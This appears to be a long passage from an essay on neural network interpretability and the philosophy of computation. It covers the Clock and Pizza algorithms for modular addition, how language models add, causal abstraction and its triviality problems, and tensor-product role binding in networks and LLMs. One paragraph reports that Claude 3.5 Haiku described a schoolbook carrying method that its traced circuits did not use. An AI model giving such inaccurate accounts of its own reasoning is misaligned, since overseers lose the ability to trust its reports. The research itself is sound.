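In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a network can add perfectly without this procedure, which they call the Clock. They trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the input. The other had constant attention weights, so its attention layer could not do the multiplication that the trigonometric identities require, of a value that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Both learned to add and typically placed the numbers on circles, but the kind with constant attention used another procedure, the Pizza.

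The Pizza works with the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On the clock face, the midpoint of 7 and 8 is at 225°, half of 450°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint is directly opposite, at 45°. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this same line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on. It can do this by doubling the angle, which turns both 225° and 45° into 90°, the position of 3. The network can double the angle without multiplying a by b, because |cos t| − |sin t| approximates cos 2t for any angle t, and units that set negative values to zero can easily compute absolute values.

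The procedure fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, but the answers are 0 and 2. More generally, the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the numbers move apart, which weakens the score:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart. They ran the constant-attention network on one circle at a time and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. On a single circle, the network got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

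The Pizza algorithm depends only on the midpoint of the two numbers' embeddings, so the same small shift to either embedding should change the logits equally. In a further test, Zhong and colleagues measured how similar the two changes were, on a scale where 100% means they always point the same way. The constant-attention network scored 99.4%, and the one with ordinary attention scored 33.4%.

Some networks may use neither procedure. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with varying amounts of attention, and only about a third met their criterion for circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

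### Are the Clock and the Pizza really different?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number to a set of candidates, and the two sets share only one number.

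A prime such as 113 doesn't split into smaller factors like this. But McCracken and colleagues argue that each frequency still picks out an approximate set of candidates, the numbers close to the right answer on that circle, and that the output layer finds the number common to all the sets. They calculate that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two versions of a search program that store their items differently.

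Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the Clock doesn't occur in practice. They trained hundreds of networks and examined the inputs to the first hidden layer. Most units there receive the sum of two cosines, one depending on *a* and the other on *b*, rather than their product. In both kinds of transformer, these inputs form a filled disc, as the Pizza requires. They also downloaded one of the original Clock networks and found the disc there.

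Their mathematical argument assumes that units add cosines in this way, which already excludes the Clock, so the claim depends on the measurements. The measurements are good evidence that both kinds of network begin in much the same way. But in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' comparison, the two kinds differed strongly on the test of small shifts, although the test didn't separate every network. They also found that a few units in networks with ordinary attention respond to the combined angle, which suggests that attention does a little of the multiplying.

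Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that a system implements an algorithm when interventions on the system have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the algorithm. On their account, one system can implement several algorithms at different levels of detail, so the Clock and the Pizza could be different procedures at one level and the same at a coarser level. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers another description, in which two-layer networks take a majority vote among waves, and *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds that some networks learn waves that are nearly square rather than smooth.

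*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* also reports networks that contain much of the procedure but can't add. Their training data had so many wrong answers that they got only 0.40% of sums right. The researchers extracted the position at which each unit's wave peaks and used these positions to build idealised networks, which got 95.8% right. This challenges Cummins's view that a machine represents numbers because its behaviour matches addition, since parts of the original networks are organised as if they could add. He could reply that the idealised networks do the adding, and that the researchers supplied the missing parts.

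### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three medium-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, represent numbers partly with circles, even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. They gave the models sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that the activation vector for a number lies roughly on a helix. One part of the vector grows steadily with the number, and the rest moves around circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit.

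To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the activations and replaced the real vectors with the fitted ones. The fitted vectors preserved much of the original vectors' effect on the answer. The researchers conclude that the models use a form of the Clock, combining the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, though they did not work out exactly how the units do this.

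Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied similar models and reached a different conclusion. They used interventions to find the parts of each model that affect its answers, then examined individual units. About 200 units in each layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough for the models to answer correctly. Many of these units respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers being in a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. No single unit finds the sum, but their combined effect gives the correct answer the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

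The two accounts are more alike than their titles suggest. A unit that favours answers ending in 5 has a period of 10, like one of the circles. In the small networks, too, several imprecise constraints combine to pick out one answer. The accounts disagree about whether the model ever forms a single representation of the sum, which the helix account requires but a collection of heuristics doesn't.

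In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with units that respond to recognisable properties, and mapped how these units influence one another. One path estimates the size of the sum. Another works on the last digit, and includes a unit that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together the two paths give 95.

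When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They found no sign of this method in the paths they traced. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to add separately. Their map comes from the substitute and may leave out some of what the model does, but it is better evidence of the model's method than the model's own description, which it would probably give however it had added the numbers.

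### Egan's view of content

All these accounts describe networks in mathematical terms, and the philosopher Frances Egan thinks such descriptions are the essential ones. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she starts from a definition of adding close to Cummins's, then distinguishes two kinds of content. *Mathematical content* concerns the function a system computes, and *cognitive content* concerns the things in the world that the computation helps with.

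One of her examples is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision. It takes in the brightness of each point in an image and calculates a mathematical function whose results mark places where brightness changes sharply. Egan holds that the filter is the kind of device it is because it computes this function, which it would still compute in a world where light behaved quite differently. She treats the description of the filter as detecting the edges of objects as a gloss, which helps us see how the calculation contributes to vision.

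Her view fits the modular-addition network well. A network that adds modulo 12 could work out that an eight-hour flight leaving at 7 arrives at 3. If we number the twelve notes of the musical scale from 0 to 11, it could also work out that eight semitones above note 7 is note 3. Nothing inside the network would have to change, and the evidence from weights, activations and ablations would be the same, so hours and notes are glosses. Lindsey and colleagues found a real example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the unit for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to work out a journal article's year of publication from its volume number.

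It is hard to decide which mathematical function is the essential one. Suppose we relabel every number in the network by doubling it modulo 113, so that 7 becomes 14 and 8 becomes 16. Their sum, 15, becomes 30, so the network still adds correctly under the new labels. Multiplying by any whole number from 1 to 112 also works. The circles fit all of these labellings equally well, and we prefer the usual one because the researchers used it in the training data.

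Some relabellings turn addition into multiplication. Cummins's argument against reading an adding machine as a multiplying machine depends on zero, so it fails for modular arithmetic if we leave zero out. Modulo 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2 to the power of 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 2 by 4, we can add their exponents, 1 and 2, to get 3, and 2 to the power of 3 is 3 modulo 5. In the same way, multiplication of the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113 has the same structure as addition modulo 112.

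Earlier researchers who looked for ordinary frequencies in networks trained to multiply found many, which suggested that multiplication requires a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabels each number by its exponent when written as a power of a fixed base, and then only a few frequencies stand out, as they do for addition. The Fourier analysis worked on Nanda and colleagues' network partly because they applied it to the right labels. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises a related objection to a theory of how training produces the circles, which is that the theory has to assume in advance that Fourier waves are relevant to modular addition.

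Egan could reply that the essential content is what all these readings share, the abstract structure of a cycle. I think this is her best answer, but it implies that "it adds numbers" is also a gloss, just as "it tells the time" is. Cummins, by contrast, took the machine's adding as the fact to be explained.

Language models raise a further problem, because they make mistakes. GPT-J got about a fifth of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums wrong. Strictly speaking, it computes a different function that often gives the same results as addition, and none of its answers are wrong for that function. To call some of them mistakes, we have to say what the model was supposed to do, which means mentioning numerals, sums and the people who ask for them. Egan can accept this, since on her account we begin a theory of vision or reaching by assuming that we succeed at the task, and then explain how. But then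 we use the gloss to decide which function to look for in the model.

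## Random networks that can be read as running any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that untrained language models can get a perfect score on a standard test of whether a network runs a particular algorithm. These models have random weights and cannot do any useful task.

The algorithm completes sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". It works out which of the two people is giving, stores the result in an inner variable, and outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues looked for it in versions of Pythia, a family of language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the versions with 160 million and 410 million weights learned to complete the sentences. But models of every size passed the test for the algorithm before they were trained.

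### How to test for an algorithm

The test comes from work on *causal abstraction*, a formal relation between a network and a simpler algorithm. Geiger and colleagues explain causal abstraction with a task from animal psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it. An obvious algorithm for this task has two inner variables. S₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, and S₂ does the same for the second pair. The answer is "yes" if S₁ equals S₂.

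The following network, simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, does the task when each object is a 0 or a 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|

The network answers "yes" if y is 0. To show that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of this network, we take four steps.

1. Describe both as sets of variables, with a rule that fixes the value of each variable from earlier ones.
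2. Give each variable in the algorithm its own group of units. S₁ gets h₁ and h₂, and S₂ gets h₃ and h₄.
3. Say which activations count as which value. S₁ is 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise, and likewise for S₂.
4. Intervene on the network, make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and compare the results. They have to agree for every intervention of this kind.

In symbols, the requirement is

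τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Run gives the values of all the variables, and τ is the mapping from step 3. Cummins's formula for the adding machine required only the button presses and the display to match the sums. This formula also requires the inner steps to match, even when someone intervenes on them.

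The usual way to interfere is an *interchange intervention*, which takes a group's activations from a run on one input and inserts them into a run on another.

| Run | Inputs | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | No |
| Second input | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | No |
| First input, with h₁ and h₂ from the second | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |

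The algorithm predicts this result because the second input supplies S₁ = 1, the first supplies S₂ = 1, and the two are equal. Neither input produces a "yes" by itself, so the network can't have got this answer by copying its answer to either one. A network's *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such trials in which it gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In an earlier paper, Geiger and four co-authors could find no groups of units that matched S₁ and S₂ in a network trained on the same task. But they found both variables after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same activation vectors along new axes that each mix several units. Researchers therefore often translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between two runs, and translate the result back. A program finds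 a good translation by adjusting it until the altered network gives the answers the algorithm predicts.

### What a flexible translation can do

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of translation. The first left the units as they were, the second was linear (essentially a rotation), and the third was a reversible neural network. A reversible network can bend the activation space in complicated ways, but it never merges two points, so it can always be run backwards.

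The 410-million-weight model began to complete the sentences only after about 3,000 training steps. Yet when an eight-layer reversible network translated between the model and the algorithm, the two matched almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. With a linear translation, the match roughly followed the model's performance and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

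On the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 units. The apparent location of the variables in the trained network depended on the choice of translation. Linear translations worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the two comparisons happen early, but reversible networks worked almost perfectly in all three layers. Even before training, the network matched the algorithm in over 80% of trials when translated with the most complex reversible network, compared with about 50% for guessing.

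An untrained model can score well because the test counts only the altered runs. Without a swap, translating the activations and then translating them back changes nothing, so the model remains as bad at the task as before. Random weights scramble the information about who gave what to whom, but they don't destroy it. When there is a swap, the translation can extract that information and produce activations that happen to lead to the right name.

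Sutter and colleagues also proved a theorem. If translations can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that does the task, provided that:

1. the possible inputs form a list, even an infinite one, as all finite texts do;
2. different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
3. in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
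4. the network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's steps in order;
5. the network gives the right output for every input.

The proof uses the second assumption to give every activation vector its own code number. Since the number identifies the input, it determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. A swap then creates new combinations of code numbers, and the translation maps each one to an activation vector that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees there are enough such vectors. The translation is in effect an enormous lookup table, the device that Cummins feared could hide a forbidden calculation inside an interpretation.

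The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The fifth excludes untrained networks, so the evidence about them comes only from the experiments. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the translation. The reversible networks never got far above 50% with one algorithm for the two-pairs task, which begins by copying the first object. When Sutter and colleagues used only 1,000 training examples, the translation fitted more than 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it didn't exceed 55%. They suspect that their reversible network was too small to memorise that many examples.

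### Many explanations of one small network

Simple translations can also produce rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found thousands of rival explanations for a tiny network using mappings that assign ranges of activation to 0 or 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The red lamp in Campbell's circuit follows the same rule.

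They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then searched each circuit for consistent ways to read its units as logic gates, and found 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. In a second search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for units that passed the interchange test perfectly. They found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network, including some for each algorithm.

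Two algorithms for XOR can differ in their inner steps. One might compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second false. Another might compute "A without B" and "B without A", then check whether either is true. Someone who asks how the network computes XOR presumably wants to know which of these it does.

The totals somewhat exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different units, and a network with spare units might really perform a step twice, so both explanations could be correct. But choosing the simplest explanation still didn't narrow them to one. Across many networks, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. It fell when the network had to compute several logic gates at once, which suggests that harder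 tasks allow fewer competing explanations. Nobody can search a language model this completely.

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation of a network doesn't need to be unique. Physicists describe the same motions with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which make identical predictions. An engineer who wants only to predict or control a network can likewise use any explanation that works. The argument is less useful to someone who claims that a network represents one thing rather than another.

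### Rocks, walls and a logic gate

Philosophers made a similar argument before anyone tested networks this way. According to Shagrir, Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him could count as running a word processor.

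Suppose one automaton has two states, A and B, and switches state at every step. A second automaton starts in A, moves to B and stays there. A rock's temperature and chemistry change slightly all the time, so it passes through a series of different physical states, p₁ to p₄. We can map either automaton onto this series.

| Step | Rock's state | First automaton | Second automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
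| 1 | p₁ | A | A |
| 2 | p₂ | B | B |
| 3 | p₃ | A | B |
| 4 | p₄ | B | B |

For the first automaton, we define A as "p₁ or p₃" and B as "p₂ or p₄". For the second, we define A as p₁ and B as "p₂, p₃ or p₄". A longer run only needs longer definitions. The argument targeted the theory that having a mind means running the right program. As *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* explains, critics of the theory conclude that buckets of water and possibly even stones would have minds too, and that calling the brain a computer has no real empirical content.

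A milder problem arises for ordinary electronics, such as a device with two inputs that outputs a high voltage if both inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
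| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The device computes AND if high means 1 and OR if high means 0. Unlike the mappings for the rock, both readings are simple, and both remain correct for inputs that nobody has tried. Campbell's lamp circuit also had two legitimate readings, but those interpreted the same pattern of ones and zeros as either numbers or truth values, while the two readings of this device produce different patterns. Méloux and colleagues excluded such relabellings from their count by fixing in advance which activations would mean 1.

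Shagrir argues that the problem extends to much more complex systems, and that existing theories of implementation allow one system to implement several different automata at once. If implementing an automaton were enough to have a mind, such a system might have several minds.

### Requiring the right causes

The mapping for the rock covers only what the rock actually does. If someone had heated the rock at step 2, it would have entered a state that appears in neither definition, and the mapping wouldn't specify what comes next. An automaton has rules for every state it could be in, including those it never enters.

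Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, rejects Putnam's argument and develops a stricter account of implementation. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, Chalmers divides an automaton's state into components, like the digits of a number. Each component must correspond to a part of the physical system, and the causal relations among the parts must mirror the automaton's rules. This excludes Putnam's mapping because the rock has no separate parts that change one another in the required way.

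One drawback is that what a system computes then depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances. Suppose an engineer removes a section of a program that a particular input never reaches. The program still goes through the same physical steps on that input, but it no longer implements the same automaton. This seems harmless for software, but stranger if a conscious experience is supposed to depend on which automaton is running, since the removed section had no effect on anything that happened. Bishop makes an objection of this kind against Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*.

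The stricter account also fails to rule out the other cases. The logic gate has the right causal structure for both AND and OR. Interchange interventions already test what a network would have done, and flexible translations pass them. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. A follower of Chalmers could require the parts to be actual units in the network, which would rule out the lookup tables. But this would also rule out rotations, so the trained network in which Geiger and his collaborators found S₁ and S₂ would no longer count as implementing the algorithm.

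### Limiting the mapping

Researchers could instead allow only rotations and other linear translations. Geiger and colleagues offer some support for this limit. If a linear translation can extract a piece of information, the next layer can probably extract it too, because it begins by taking weighted sums. The limit excludes the lookup tables in the theorem. It also gave sensible results for the largest Pythia model, where the algorithm appeared as the model learned the task.

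However, a linear translation would miss information that some networks store in other ways. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that encode which symbol it is in a vector's direction and its place in the sequence in the vector's size. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between missing such information and allowing trivial matches the "non-linear representation dilemma". They find no principled way to trade simplicity against accuracy, and note that researchers never settled the same question about how powerful a probe should be. Even their linear translations sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so a linear translation may also compute part of the answer.

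Limiting the translations also does not narrow the explanations to one. The mappings that Méloux and colleagues counted left the units unchanged, so they were simpler than rotations.

### Requiring predictions

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that even a contrived translation shows that a network implements an algorithm, because an experimenter can use it to change the network's answers in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such implementation explains what the network does.

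They illustrate this with a circuit for the two-pairs task. One part, D₁, checks whether the first pair matches, and another, D₂, works out the final answer from all four objects in a single step. No part checks the second pair separately. But the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same value, so we can read S₂ from the two together and treat the circuit as running the usual algorithm. To change S₁ under this reading, an experimenter has to force D₁ to a new value and also replace the rule that D₂ follows, because D₁ has no effect on the answer. This gives the experimenter full control over the circuit, but most people would say that the circuit solves the task in a different way.

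Geiger and colleagues trace this intuition to what people want from explanations. We usually want to know about more than the inputs we have already tried. If a child compares shapes and faces by the usual algorithm, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we expect the child to compare arrows correctly. If the child fails, the inner state we took to mean "same" meant at most "same face". An interpretation should therefore let us predict what happens with new inputs, and ideally after further training.

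At least one of the translations for untrained models does not meet this requirement. It failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with names that were not in the translation's own training data. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names, rather than where a model represents the giver. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how models would behave on altered tasks. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version changes the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

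The drawback is that whether an explanation is good now depends on which new inputs we care about. A translation that works for a thousand names but fails for others might be adequate for one purpose and useless for another. Testing predictions also can't distinguish between interpretations that agree on every input, so both interpretations of the logic gate remain possible.

### Computation without content

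In *Does Every Physical System Compute?* the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini denies that computation requires representation, which avoids the problem of the gate. He recommends a mechanistic account, on which only special sorts of systems compute. On this account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process inputs according to a rule, and the rule concerns physical differences such as high and low voltage, whatever they stand for. A rock has no such function, so it doesn't compute. The gate performs one computation, giving a high output only for two high inputs, and "AND" and "OR" are two labels for it.

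This goes further than Egan's view, on which mathematical content is essential to what a device computes. Piccinini's account would also explain why a perfect score doesn't make an untrained model a sentence-completer, since neither training nor design has given its parts that function. But training selects a network for its outputs, and many arrangements of inner steps would produce the same ones, so we can't determine each unit's function from that selection alone. We also can't use the mechanistic account to determine whether a unit represents the giver or the number two, because it deliberately leaves content out.

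### What an interpretation has to show

A mapping that passes the interchange test is no longer enough to support an interpretive claim about a network. Its proponents also have to show that:

- the mapping doesn't do the task itself, which they can check by repeating the whole search on an untrained network, a control that is equally useful for sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features;
- the interpretation correctly predicts what the network does with kinds of input that played no part in finding the mapping;
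- rival algorithms fail a test on which their predictions differ, as the test of small shifts separated the Clock from the Pizza;
- something beyond the network's inner structure, such as the source of its inputs or the use of its outputs, favours the proposed content over others that fit equally well.

The circles in Nanda and colleagues' addition network do well on the first point, because the Fourier transform is a fixed formula that nobody adjusted to make the network's answers come out right. They do less well on the last point, because the same circles would work equally well for adding hours or musical intervals.

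## Lists and sentences encoded as roles and fillers

The algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tested had only one or two inner variables. A network that represents a whole sentence has to store several words at once and how they are arranged, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words but mean different things.

This is a difficulty for the common assumption that an activation vector is a sum of vectors for separate concepts. If e(cats) is the vector for "cats", and so on, then

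e(cats) + e(chase) + e(dogs) = e(dogs) + e(chase) + e(cats).

Both sentences get the same vector, so later layers can't recover which animal is chasing the other. Cognitive scientists use the term *binding problem* for the question of how a network or a brain keeps track of which item goes with which position. The problem also arises outside language, as in subtraction, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4.

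A network could avoid the problem by having an unrelated vector for every combination, such as one for "cats" as subject and another for "cats" as object. But this would resemble the phrase book that Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted with ordinary speakers, because learning one vector wouldn't help the network learn the other. It would also be wasteful, requiring a million vectors for 50,000 words and 20 positions.

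### Multiplying words by positions

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) offers a solution that needs only one vector for each word and one for each position. The words are *fillers* and the positions are *roles*. To bind a filler to a role, we take the *tensor product* of their vectors, which means multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. In an example from McCoy's *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP* (2025), the tensor product of [9, 5] and [10, 100, 1000] is a grid with 90, 900 and 9000 in one row and 50, 500 and 5000 in the other. The sum of the grids for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

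McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a slightly more general version:

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The matrix W turns the grid into a vector of the right length and can mix the grid's numbers, and b is a constant vector.

Their smallest example encodes pairs of letters. Each letter is a single number, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3. The role "first" is [1, 0] and the role "second" is [0, 1]. If W changes nothing and b is zero, the pair CA works out as follows:

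C in first place: 3 × [1, 0] = [3, 0]

A in second place: 1 × [0, 1] = [0, 1]

CA: [3, 0] + [0, 1] = [3, 1]

The pair AC is encoded as [1, 3] and CA as [3, 1], so the encoding preserves order. To find the letter in a given role, we multiply the pair's vector by the role's vector, number by number, and add the results. For CA, the first role gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, which is C, and the second gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which is A. Smolensky calls this step *unbinding*.

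Exact unbinding requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If both roles were [1, 1], for example, CA and AC would both be encoded as [4, 4]. When there are too many roles for linear independence, unbinding can still be quite accurate.

We can read the letters directly from the vector [3, 1], but W usually makes this impossible. For example, W might replace the two numbers with their sum and difference.

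| Pair | Before W | After W |
|---|---|---|
| CA | [3, 1] | [4, 2] |
| AC | [1, 3] | [4, −2] |
| CB | [3, 2] | [5, 1] |
| BA | [2, 1] | [3, 1] |

None of the numbers in the last column stands for a letter, and [3, 1] now represents BA. But the letters are still easy to recover. Half the sum of the two numbers gives the first letter, and half their difference gives the second. Both are weighted sums, which the units in the next layer compute anyway.

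### Replacing part of a network with an equation

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. In 2019, McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky investigated whether networks learn something similar without being designed to. They applied a new method, DISCOVER, to recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. The 2026 study extends the method to other kinds of network, including large language models.

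One of the networks in the 2026 study reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its *encoder* reads the list and produces a vector of 64 numbers, and its *decoder* writes the reversed list using only this vector. The vector must therefore encode both the letters and their positions. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the network, and all ten reversed every list in a test set of new lists.

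The researchers then chose a set of roles and fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to make the equation's output as close as possible to the encoder's. They replaced the encoder with the equation and gave the resulting vector for each new list to the original decoder. They measured success by the proportion of lists that the decoder still reversed without a mistake.

Trivial matches are less of a danger here than in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, because the fitting program tries only to match the encoder's vectors and never uses the decoder's answers. The equation is also quite rigid. If the roles are positions counted from the left, its vectors have to satisfy

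v(Q M Z) − v(Q S) + v(V S) = v(V M Z),

and similar equations for other letters. Nothing forces a network's vectors to do the same.

McCoy and colleagues compared five sets of roles, shown here for the list Q M Z C.

| Roles | Role of M | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | Second | 6 |
| Position from the right | Third from last | 6 |
| Position from both ends | Second from the left and third from last | 21 |
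| Neighbouring letters | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| No positions | Present in the list | 1 |

The decoder was almost perfect with positions counted from both ends, and the worst of the ten copies scored 99.98%. It did nearly as well with positions counted from the right but badly with positions counted from the left, which makes sense for a network that starts its answer with the last letter. It also did badly when position was ignored.

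The researchers repeated the comparison with two other tasks, copying a list and interleaving letters from its two ends, and with three other kinds of network. One was a transformer whose decoder could use only a single vector, which therefore had to hold the whole list. Positions counted from both ends gave an average score of more than 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and network, and at least 97.3% in the other. The roles that fitted best depended on the task. Counting from the left generally suited copying and counting from the right suited reversing, but neither was enough for most of the interleaving networks.

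The neighbouring-letter roles, which resemble the triples of sounds in Rumelhart and McClelland's verb network, always did worse than positions from both ends, despite having 729 roles to fit instead of 21. So having more numbers to adjust doesn't by itself explain the good scores. When the researchers trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, which makes the original order irrelevant, the equation without positions worked reasonably well. This control shows that the method doesn't find a strong dependence on order in every network.

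### Sentences in seven language models

Each layer of a language model produces a separate vector for every *token* (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), not one vector for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for a full stop might summarise the sentence before it, since the full stop is the first token at which the whole sentence is available. They tested this in seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

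They first trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone, counting a reconstruction as correct only if every word was right. The network made no mistakes on sentences like "The spy helped the poet" at any layer they examined. It usually reproduced more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns, and more than half of a set of more complicated sentences.

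Next they replaced the full stop's vector with one from a fitted equation. For the simple sentences, an equation with the roles subject, verb and object gave perfect reconstructions. For the lists, an equation with positions counted from both ends as roles did about as well as the real vectors. For the complicated sentences, positions in the word order worked much better than grammatical positions, even when the researchers retrained the separate network to produce a diagram of each sentence's grammar. So the full stop's vector seems to store mainly word order.

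For the complicated sentences, the reconstructions were often better with the equation than with the language model's own vectors. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors only approximately have the structure in the equation, and that the equation supplies a clean version of it, as the five cosines did for the addition network. But what the equation leaves out isn't necessarily noise, and might help the language model with something other than remembering the sentence.

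These tests also can't show that a language model uses the structure, because the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentences.

### Replacing the vectors inside GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, uses this structure itself. They gave it arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, logical syllogisms, short computer programs, and three grammatical tasks: making sentences passive, changing them to the present tense, and turning them into questions. They replaced the model's vectors for the part of the input that varied, in all 25 layers, then let the model write its answer.

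In the best equation, each token's vector contained that token and every earlier one. The roles, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list called x", depended on the task. GPT-OSS did almost as well with vectors computed from this equation as with its own. The largest drop was about 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic. An equation in which each vector contained only its own token did worse, so a token's vector appears to combine several pieces of information.

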